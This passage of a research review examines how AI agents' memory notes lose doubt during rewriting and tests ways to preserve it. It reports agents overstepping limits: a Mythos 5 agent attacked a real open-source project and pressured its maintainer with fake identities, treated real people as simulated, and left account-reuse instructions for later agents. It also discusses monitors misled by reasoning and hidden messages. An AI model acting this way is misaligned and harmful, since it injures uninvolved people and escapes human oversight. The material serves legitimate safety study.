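3. The hedge disappears, either then or in a later rewrite.
4. A later session reads the thought as settled.
5. The agent acts on it.
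6. Nothing corrects it.

#### Thoughts about overseers and aims

Agents have tentative thoughts about their situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises. Most of the models considered, in most runs, whether the internet services they had reached were simulated. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, considered whether the exercise was a test of its alignment in 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Such thoughts also occur in real work. OpenAI has reported that in 0.76% of internal traffic, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation.

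There is less evidence that agents have tentative thoughts about aims of their own. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. But a model could consider sabotage without attempting it, so this result does not show how often such thoughts occur.

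#### A doubtful assumption in a real summary

The evidence that agents write down passing thoughts about goals and drop the hedges is indirect. For example, in an incident at AISI, a doubtful assumption about people entered a summary.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing agents on a hacking exercise with open internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. The agent's compaction summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems.

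The assumption was false, but the investigation does not trace its wording to an earlier, hedged version. The incident shows that a summary can state a mistaken assumption as fact, but it does not show that compaction removed a doubt.

#### Whether changing the summary changes the action

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much the summary mattered. They compacted the session just before the agent submitted the malicious code, then replaced the misleading words in the summary. They also added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

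After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25.

Correcting the facts in the summary changed the model's answers but not its actions, while a direct instruction usually stopped the attack. If other notes work the same way, a passing intention recorded as an instruction could be more dangerous than a belief recorded with too much confidence. The result also makes it unlikely that the words "persona" and "sim" were the main cause of the attack. The investigators suspect that Mythos 5 reasoned toward whatever conclusion let it complete its task. Even in the runs with all 16 clarifications, it called the maintainer simulated more often as the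 task went on, so an agent can become more certain without any rewriting.

A stray thought about goals would not be supported by an assigned task, so it might be easier to correct. But text from one run can influence another. In the AISI incident, an agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. Those agents were all working on the same exercise, so the instructions helped them with a task they already had.

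#### What corrects a mistaken belief

Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. In another, Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

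When new instances of Mythos 5 saw each tool result without the earlier session, they judged the evidence better and were much more likely to treat it as a sign of a real system. This suggests that the session had biased the original agent. A fresh reader might therefore catch a mistaken note more easily than an agent that has read all the other notes. Anthropic's measurements of the model's internal activity also weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

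#### The missing experiment

Neither investigation concerns a standing aim. AISI attributes its agents' actions to the exercise they were trying to solve, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

No published experiment appears to have followed a tentative goal through repeated rewriting. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, an essay by a researcher working with AISI staff, lists how many compactions misalignment can survive as a question still to test. Its preliminary results suggest that advanced models sometimes continue misaligned actions when researchers start them partway through a session that already contains such actions. Those sessions begin with misaligned reasoning or actions rather than a passing doubt.

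To test the argument, researchers could put a hedged aim among ordinary project notes, have a model consolidate the notes many times, and then give an agent tasks where the aim would affect what it does. They would need matching runs with the aim stated without hedges and with no aim.

### How much depends on the weakest step

The probabilities in this table are invented and only illustrate how the steps combine. The steps begin with one tentative thought about aims, and each probability is the chance that a step happens if all the previous ones have.

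| Step | Starting values | Hedge always lost | Thought rarely written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thought enters the notes | 20% | 20% | 0.2% |
| The hedge disappears | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| A later session reads it as settled | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The agent acts on it | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Nothing corrects it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All five happen | 0.96% | 2.4% | 0.0096% |

Even if every hedge disappeared, the probability that a passing thought becomes a standing aim would only rise from about 1% to 2.4%. If agents almost never wrote such thoughts down, it would fall to about 0.01%. The whole sequence can't be more likely than its least likely step, so better measurements of lost hedges would not settle the question unless we also knew how often agents record thoughts about their aims.

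The steps may also share causes, which could make several of them more likely at once. An agent that already leans toward an aim might write it down more prominently, word it more firmly and resist correction. Redwood Research calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" because they give an agent a reason to recruit other instances to the same goal.

The table covers only one note, but a session that reads an aim may write it down again. If each note led to an average of 0.8 new copies, there would be five notes on average, including the original, before the aim died out. If each note led to more than one new copy on average, the aim could keep spreading until something removed it.

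### Objections and replies

Most notes are about files, errors and test results, not about what the agent wants. But with enough sessions, even rare events can happen often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents run a million sessions a day and one in 10,000 includes a tentative thought about aims. With the starting values in the table, about one of these thoughts a day would become a standing aim. Most of these aims would probably be trivial, and each would reach only the agents that read the same memory store.

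Memory systems also omit most doubtful claims instead of restating them as fact. A passing thought about oversight is less useful to the next session than a guess about the timeouts, so it seems even more likely to disappear. Thoughts about permission are different because they affect the work. An agent that is about to change a server has a practical reason to record "the user probably allows this".

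#### Reading the notes

People can read plain-text notes and delete anything alarming. This should work well for a note about gaining influence over a company, with or without a hedge. It would work less well for "skip review for configuration changes", which looks like an ordinary team preference even if the original thought began with "maybe".

A model's reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour. Redwood Research recommends keeping memory readable, but warns that this may put a developer at a competitive disadvantage and that models may be able to hide messages in ordinary text.

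#### Training and current abilities

In the discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread*, a commenter argues that selection among text memories is weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, so memory probably won't produce a desire for power if training hasn't. The commenter expects careless work and cheating on tasks to spread first. The reply is that the concern does not depend on ambitious goals being simpler or easier to find.

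Results from recent models partly support this objection. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test more often, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect one. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where it would have called the attack harmful if asked, so training a model to give good answers does not guarantee that it will behave well during a long task. According to Redwood Research, testing before release is also limited because a developer can build a large artificial memory but may be unable to reproduce the long history that would shape a real one.

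Current agents may also be too unreliable to pursue a hidden aim for long. Redwood Research reports that this was a key part of the reasoning in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood largely agrees but expects this barrier to disappear soon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a low rating to the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It also lists as a limitation that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

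#### Good resolutions

Losing a hedge can also make an agent safer. For example, "I should probably ask before deleting data" might become "always ask before deleting data". In Chu's tests, accidental changes introduced more unsupported restrictions than false permissions.

That balance may not hold when an agent is struggling to finish a task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. A single false permission can also do more harm than many unnecessary requests for approval.

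## Tests of ways to keep doubt in stored notes

Developers can try to protect a hedge when a model writes a note, when the software checks the note before saving it, or when an agent reads it later. Researchers have tested remedies at all three points, though seldom on an agent's own guesses.

### Instructions for the writer

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to keep the doubt. *From 'May' to 'Is'*, the study of repeated paraphrases, tested this by adding three instructions to its science prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and don't change the certainty. With all three, the share of rewrites that changed in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting.

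Only the instruction about certainty removed the lean toward firmer claims. With it, 19.4% of paraphrases sounded surer than their source and 20.7% less sure, compared with 26.7% and 23.9% under the original prompt. The judge still flagged about 40% as changed, though some of these are probably false alarms. An even split between the two kinds of error doesn't help an agent that depends on a particular note. The agent skips a test it needs if a guess about the connection pool comes out firm, and repeats a test unnecessarily if a tested fact comes out doubtful. The researchers suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty, but they did not test this.

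More specific instructions worked better in memory systems. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon instructed the memory-extraction model to keep any hedge, attribution or sign of a claim's age. On second-hand claims about Alice's promotion, the rate of wrongful grants fell from 0.45 to 0.10, while escalations rose by the same amount, from 0.35 to 0.70, so the avoided grants seem to have become requests for a person to decide. When the source was confident and authoritative, the stored memory stayed firm and the agent escalated nothing, which shows that the prompt did not add doubt to every claim.

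Zhan and colleagues tested a similar instruction on many more cases. They required models to store a marked claim and told them to preserve who made it, how uncertain it was and whether the user had agreed. With this instruction, the share of unauthorized claims that the models upgraded fell from 55.8% to 9.9%. The models stored about as many of the claims as before, so they weren't avoiding errors by leaving claims out. But a coding agent that summarizes a long session wouldn't have the claims marked for it, and would have to notice for itself which of its remarks were guesses.

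### The format of the note

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon tested whether the same doubt survives better in one format than in another. A note about the connection pool could put the doubt in a bracketed aside:

```
The connection pool causes the timeouts (per my own reasoning; not tested)
```

It could also put the doubt in labelled fields:

```
The connection pool causes the timeouts
SOURCE: my own reasoning
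CERTAINTY: not tested
```

Kwon wrote 60 claims in both formats, on subjects that included project work, medicine and scheduling. A model compressed each note together with seven unrelated ones, such as one giving the time of a regular meeting, into a maximum of either 25 or 12 words. Both formats had the same neighbouring notes in the same positions, and Kwon ran each combination three times. A model that saw only the compressed text and the claim decided whether the text stated the claim as fact, qualified it or left it out.

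Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the claim's epistemic status in 30.3% of cases with labelled fields and 14.4% with bracketed asides, a difference of 15.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% of cases with fields and 40.8% with asides, a difference of 15.3 points. The advantage was spread across many claims. On Haiku, 37 claims did better with fields and 2 with asides, and on Sonnet, 30 did better with fields and 8 with asides.

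Sonnet stored about a quarter of the claims as fact when the doubt was in brackets and under a tenth when it was in fields. Haiku's share fell from 22% to 14%. Even with fields, Haiku lost the epistemic status of most claims, often by dropping the whole claim, which is usually less dangerous for an agent than storing a guess as fact.

These limits are far tighter than those in real memory systems. Twelve words for eight notes is one and a half words per note, whereas Claude Code loads up to 200 lines of its main memory file. The effect was small when Kwon allowed more room, although Kwon tested only a set of ten claims that way. The results therefore apply best to a memory store that is nearly full, or to compaction that leaves little space for each finding.

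#### How reliable the result is

The first version of the experiment used only those ten claims, all about office work. At the two tight limits, fields did better by only 3.7 points on each model, and the confidence intervals included zero. Kwon wrote the other 50 claims after seeing this result, so Kwon may have chosen claims that suited the hypothesis.

To rule that out, Kwon wrote another 60 claims and published a prediction before running them. Kwon would count the effect as not replicated if a test across claims gave a p-value of 0.05 or more, and the predicted size as wrong if the difference fell outside 8 to 25 points. The difference was 15.6 points, with fields doing better on 38 claims and asides on one. This rules out selection after the fact, but the replication used only Haiku, and a habit in how Kwon writes could still explain the result because Kwon wrote all the claims.

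Models from the same family also did the compressing and the judging. Kwon labelled 50 of the outputs by hand, without knowing their format, and agreed with the judging model on 43. That supports the judge's general accuracy, but 50 outputs are too few to show that the judge's errors don't favour one format.

#### Length, labels and wording

Unlike the aside, labelled fields have labels and separate lines, and they are slightly longer. Kwon therefore tested four more formats on the same claims, including an aside padded with the sentence "Filed with the rest." The padding made that note the longest of all but added no information about doubt. The table's four middle rows are derived from the differences that Kwon reports.

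| Format of the doubt | Status kept, Haiku 4.5 | Status kept, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed aside | 14% | 41% |
| Bracketed aside, plus padding | 15% | 31% |
| Separate lines without labels | 21% | 43% |
| Fragment after the claim: "Per my own reasoning; not tested." | 21% | 54% |
| Full sentences: "This came from my own reasoning. It is not tested." | 34% | 54% |
| Labelled fields | 30% | 56% |

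Padding helped neither model, so length does not explain the advantage of fields. It appears to have hurt Sonnet, but Kwon got the opposite result from a word-list checker run on the same outputs, so the harm may be an artefact of the judge.

Adding labels to separate lines helped both models, by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Turning the fragment into full sentences gained 12.5 points on Haiku but almost nothing on Sonnet, which gained more from removing the brackets. Testing only one model would have given a misleading picture of how much full sentences help, so developers choosing a format would do well to test it on the model that will rewrite their notes.

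Full sentences preserved doubt about as well as fields, though the data can't show that the two are equal. So an agent that writes "I have not tested this" as a separate sentence may gain little from switching to fields.

Every format in the experiment states the claim flatly and adds the doubt afterwards. Kwon did not test "the pool may cause the timeouts", where the hedge is part of the claim. That hedge could be more likely to survive, because a model can't remove "may" by cutting the end of the note. The wording also seems safer for a model that later reads the note, since "probably" and "may" inside a claim changed most models' decisions in the access tests.

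#### Conflicting sources

Fields did worst when sources disagreed. In one claim, a sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin. The format has one line for the source, so both reports had to share it. Three of the six claims on which fields did worst had conflicting sources, and across all seven such claims, fields had almost no advantage on Sonnet.

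This sort of disagreement is common in debugging, such as when a log points to the connection pool but a colleague blames the network. A format with a separate line for each source might solve the problem, but Kwon has not tested one.

The main experiment supplied fields that were already filled in. In a small pilot, a model filled in the fields itself from ten sources. It completed every field each time, and the number of stored memories that passed Kwon's checker rose from three to seven out of ten.

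### Checking a note against its source

Software can also check a note for lost doubt before storing it. Kwon's FACTWASH is a free program that does this with word lists instead of a language model. It works in three steps:

1. For each sentence in the note, it finds the source sentence that shares the most content words with it.
2. It looks in both for signs of negation, conditions, hedges, attributions and dates. For hedges it also reads the neighbouring source sentences, because people often write things like "Not sure though" separately.
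3. If the source has a sign that the note lacks, it flags the note, naming the kind of loss and the words involved.

If no source sentence matches, the program marks the note as uncheckable instead of passing it. Two further checks look for conclusions stored without their supporting figures and for totals that no longer add up.

#### Why word lists suit negation better

A list can cover nearly all the common ways to write "not" in English, but it can't cover every hedge, because writers can express doubt with phrases like "my sense is" or "I wouldn't bet on it" as well as "may" and "probably". Kwon tested the lists of negations and hedges on sentences from news, encyclopedias and biomedical papers in which other researchers had already marked both kinds of phrase. For each kind, precision is the share of flagged phrases that were correctly identified, and recall is the share of marked phrases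 that the program found.

| Kind of phrase | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Condition | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hedge | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 |

Adding terms to the lists helped only a little. Three new terms raised recall for negation from 0.88 to 0.94, after which no other candidate met Kwon's standard for inclusion. In another test, Kwon added forty terms to catch a set of unusual hedges and attributions. Recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%, but on a new set of unusual phrases it was only 14%. Three more rounds of additions brought it to 29%, or four cases out of 14.

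#### Results on whole notes

The program did much better on entries from real memory software than on unusual phrasing. Kwon compared the program with a language model that read the source and the note and judged whether the note would mislead a later reader.

| Test set | FACTWASH precision | FACTWASH recall | Claude Haiku 4.5 precision | Claude Haiku 4.5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 entries from memory software | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
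| 46 items with unusual phrasing | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The 0.95 is probably too high, because Kwon used entries from the same runs to set the program's matching threshold. On the Enron emails, where dropped hedges were mostly harmless, precision was only 0.34.

The model had low recall on real entries even though it interpreted unusual hedges well. Its explanation for passing misleading notes was that they captured "the core fact", which suggests that it checked whether the claim had survived and overlooked the doubt. Claude Sonnet 5 found half of the misleading entries, still far fewer than the word lists did. Kwon tried only one set of instructions, and explicit instructions to check for lost hedges might work better.

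When Kwon narrowed the question to whether a single sentence contained a hedge or an attribution, the model's recall was 17 and 15 points higher than that of the word lists, with similar precision. But when the model was allowed to add flags on real entries, all three it added were wrong. The released program therefore only lets the model remove flags.

#### Scope conditions and repeated rewrites

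FACTWASH can't detect a lost scope condition. If "Alice can access the test server" becomes "Alice has server access", the rewrite drops the limit without dropping any word on the program's lists. FACTWASH would also miss the loss of "only on the test server" from a note about timeouts, and many of the conditions that agents dropped from their lessons. Kwon tried flagging every dropped modifier, but this flagged 86 of 89 acceptable entries, because ordinary shortening routinely drops modifiers.

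Kwon also ran three chains of repeated rewrites. The program flagged the step where the last recognizable hedge disappeared, but one chain of paraphrases moved so far from the original wording that the program could no longer check it. The program also needs the source, so it can't help once only a note without hedges remains.

#### Repairs that did not last

A hedge restored to an agent's notes may still be missing from the stored memory. In a pilot for *Explicit, Not Longer*, a checker compared an agent's notes from ten sessions with their sources and prompted the model to restore what it had dropped. The model repaired eight of the notes, using 23.4% more input tokens. A later step compressed the notes into stored memories, and the final verdict did not change for any of the ten.

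The model had usually restored the doubt in brackets, as in "(per informal report)", and compression removed it again in all four of those notes. Four other repairs happened to use labelled lines, and three of them survived. Eight notes are too few to prove anything, but Kwon got the idea for the experiment on formats from them.

Labelled fields also make checking easier. A program can detect an empty source line without recognizing every possible hedge, but it can't verify that a filled-in line is correct. If an agent writes "CERTAINTY: confirmed" beside an untested guess, the program won't catch the error.

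### How agents use doubtful notes

A developer who can't fix the notes might instead warn the agent that reads them. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tried two kinds of warning on the agent that handles access requests. One was a tag beside the claim, marking it as unverified. The other was an instruction not to trust the note and to escalate any decision that depended on it.

The first two columns of the table show the rates of wrongful grants without and with the tag, for a note that Kwon placed in the prompt and for one that mem0 wrote. The last column shows how often the tag made an agent escalate a request it could have decided from a correct note.

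| Model | Note in the prompt | Note from mem0 | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 → 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 → 0.33 | 0.72 → 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.28 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.72 → 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.00 |

The tag was unreliable in both tests, and the models it helped most in one test were the ones it helped least in the other. But all five models almost never granted a request when the note itself described Alice's clearance as "recorded but never verified". Kwon's explanation is that a hedge inside a sentence changes what the sentence claims, while a tag beside a confident sentence leaves the claim as it was. This is plausible, but the tests differed in more than where the doubt appeared.

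The instruction not to trust the note stopped all the wrongful grants, but it also made every model escalate every request when the note was correct. The agents had no other information about Alice, so if they followed the instruction, they had no basis for deciding a request themselves.

#### A second source

Kwon then gave three of the models a company directory to check the note against. When the note gave Alice's clearance as admin and the directory listed her as a viewer, the agents followed the directory. They got every decision right and escalated none. Agents also followed the directory when the note was a flat assertion with no warning, so the improvement came from the second source rather than the instruction.

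The directory was always right, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the second source is out of date. The second source also has to be independent of the note, so an older copy of the same guess wouldn't count. A coding agent is unlikely to have a directory of what causes timeouts, but it can run a test, which serves the same purpose.

#### Labels for authority

Zhan and colleagues tested machine-readable labels that record what a memory may be used for. "Authorized" means the user stated or approved the claim, "attested" means the assistant made it, and "unendorsed" means it came from a tool. The table compares these labels with simpler warnings, using results averaged over seven models. A useful remedy should lower the values in the first column without lowering those in the second.

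| What the agent received with the memory | Prohibited actions taken | Authorized actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The source, stated in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| A general warning that memories may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The strictest label for any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The correct label and the source in the sentence | 2.7% | 53.9% |

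The general warning and the strictest label reduced both kinds of action equally, so they only made agents less willing to act. Correct labels let the agents tell the cases apart, but when given the label alone, GPT-5.4 mini still took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases, while no other model exceeded 2%.

The researchers supplied those labels. In the test where Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on memories it had written itself, they also had Qwen3.7-Max trace each memory to the message that supported it. A fixed rule then set the label based on whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Prohibited actions fell from 16.9% of cases to none, while the number of authorized tasks completed went from 139 to 140 out of 350. Zhan and colleagues had chosen Gemini because it followed labels best in a preliminary comparison, so other models might not reach zero.

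These labels would do little for an agent's notes about its own work. Everything the assistant writes gets the same label, so "I tested the pool and it causes the timeouts" would be labeled the same as "I suspect the pool". Such notes need a label that shows whether the agent ran a test, which the rule can't determine from who wrote the message.

### Keeping the evidence with each belief

Another approach is to store each belief as an entry with its own evidence and let only new evidence change the belief's status. Rewording the entry would then not change how far the agent may rely on it.

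#### Rules that have to earn their use

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores predictions of the form "under condition C, action A produces result Y". Each prediction has a record of the observations for and against it, and the system adds to this record without rewriting earlier entries. In the household and key-and-door tests, a prediction could guide the agent's plans only after it had held in at least two separate episodes and with at least two different objects. When counting support, the system leaves out the observation that suggested the prediction, any success that came from relying on it, and the agent's summary of what happened, so that the same evidence isn't counted twice.

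In one example from ALFWorld, the simulated household, the agent was handling bread when the system formed the rule that cooling an object works only if the agent is holding it at the open fridge. A later task with lettuce supported the rule, and the agent then used it to cool a mug, finishing in ten decisions. A comparison agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, failed, and never recovered.

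Wang and colleagues measured task success. On ALFWorld without a memory of past actions, the system solved 66% of tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% with GPT-5.4, while the comparison agent solved 43% and 45%. In a grid world called MiniGrid, the key that opened a door changed halfway through without notice. The system dropped its outdated rule, tested the other keys and recovered. It solved 79% of episodes on the two main versions of that task, compared with 0.4% for the agent without learned rules.

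The clearest benefit came from active experiments, without which success fell to the level of the comparison agent. The results do not show that withholding trust from untested beliefs also helped. Success on MiniGrid was almost the same when a rule could guide plans after a single supporting observation (68.3%) as with the full requirement (69.6%). The researchers report this as a null result and note that MiniGrid is deterministic, so an action that works once will work again under the same conditions. Intermittent timeouts are different, because they might stop by chance just after an agent enlarges the pool.

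The study also doesn't show what would happen if an agent had to turn a thought like "it may be the pool" into an entry of this kind, because in all four test environments ordinary code, rather than the language model, derived the predictions from logged actions, observations and measurements.

#### A registry of hypotheses

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives an agent a registry for its own hypotheses. The agent enters each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. The software keeps every earlier value. A hypothesis counts as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it shelves it and gives a reason. In one case, a hypothesis started at 0.35, and the agent marked it refuted after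 new evidence lowered it to 0.16.

In this registry, an agent might enter "the connection pool causes the timeouts" at 0.5. A later session could not treat the claim as supported until someone attached a test result that raised the number.

The researchers tried the protocol on three questions about crystal structures. An agent without the registry spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while the agent with the registry regularly went from a test to evidence to a changed probability. But the comparison counted only explicitly stated belief updates, and only the agent with the registry had a tool for stating them. Each agent was also run just three times. The result shows that a capable agent will use the registry, but it doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are more accurate.

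The agent's confidence could still grow too easily in two ways. First, the agent itself decides whether its evidence is sound and how far to move the probability. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned, which could mean that the agent judged well or that it didn't test those hypotheses hard enough. Second, when the agent merged several hypotheses into one, it gave the new hypothesis a starting probability that averaged 0.81, already above the threshold for support. If the agent then attached evidence that had also supported the original hypotheses, it would count that evidence twice.

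The protocol's results also depend on the model. GPT-5.5 settled every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4 mini left an average of 36% open. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results.

### Costs and the kinds of claim tested

The registry is the only one of these remedies tested mainly on an agent's own hypotheses, but Takahara and Mizoguchi did not check whether agents in later sessions act in line with the recorded probabilities.

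| Remedy | Main cost | Claims used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to keep doubt | A longer prompt, more escalations | Published findings, remarks about Alice, customer service conversations |
| Labelled fields | A prompt change, slightly longer notes | Claims that Kwon wrote |
| FACTWASH | False alarms, and the source must still exist | Annotated texts, second-hand remarks, emails |
| "Unverified" tag | Needless escalations on most models | Notes about clearances and budgets |
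| Instruction not to trust notes | A person has to make every decision | Notes about clearances and budgets |
| Second source | Someone has to keep it accurate | Notes about clearances |
| Authority labels | A model has to trace each memory to its source | Claims by users, assistants and tools |
| Evidence record for each prediction | About 2 to 8.5 model calls per decision, and outcomes that software can log | Rules that code derived from actions and measurements |
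| Registry of hypotheses | Extra tool calls for each hypothesis and piece of evidence | The agent's own hypotheses |

The downside of keeping a hedge also depends on what the agent can do to resolve the doubt. In the access tests, an agent that doubted a note could only pass the request to a person. A coding agent that reads "not tested" can often run the test itself, so the same caution may take a few minutes of computing.
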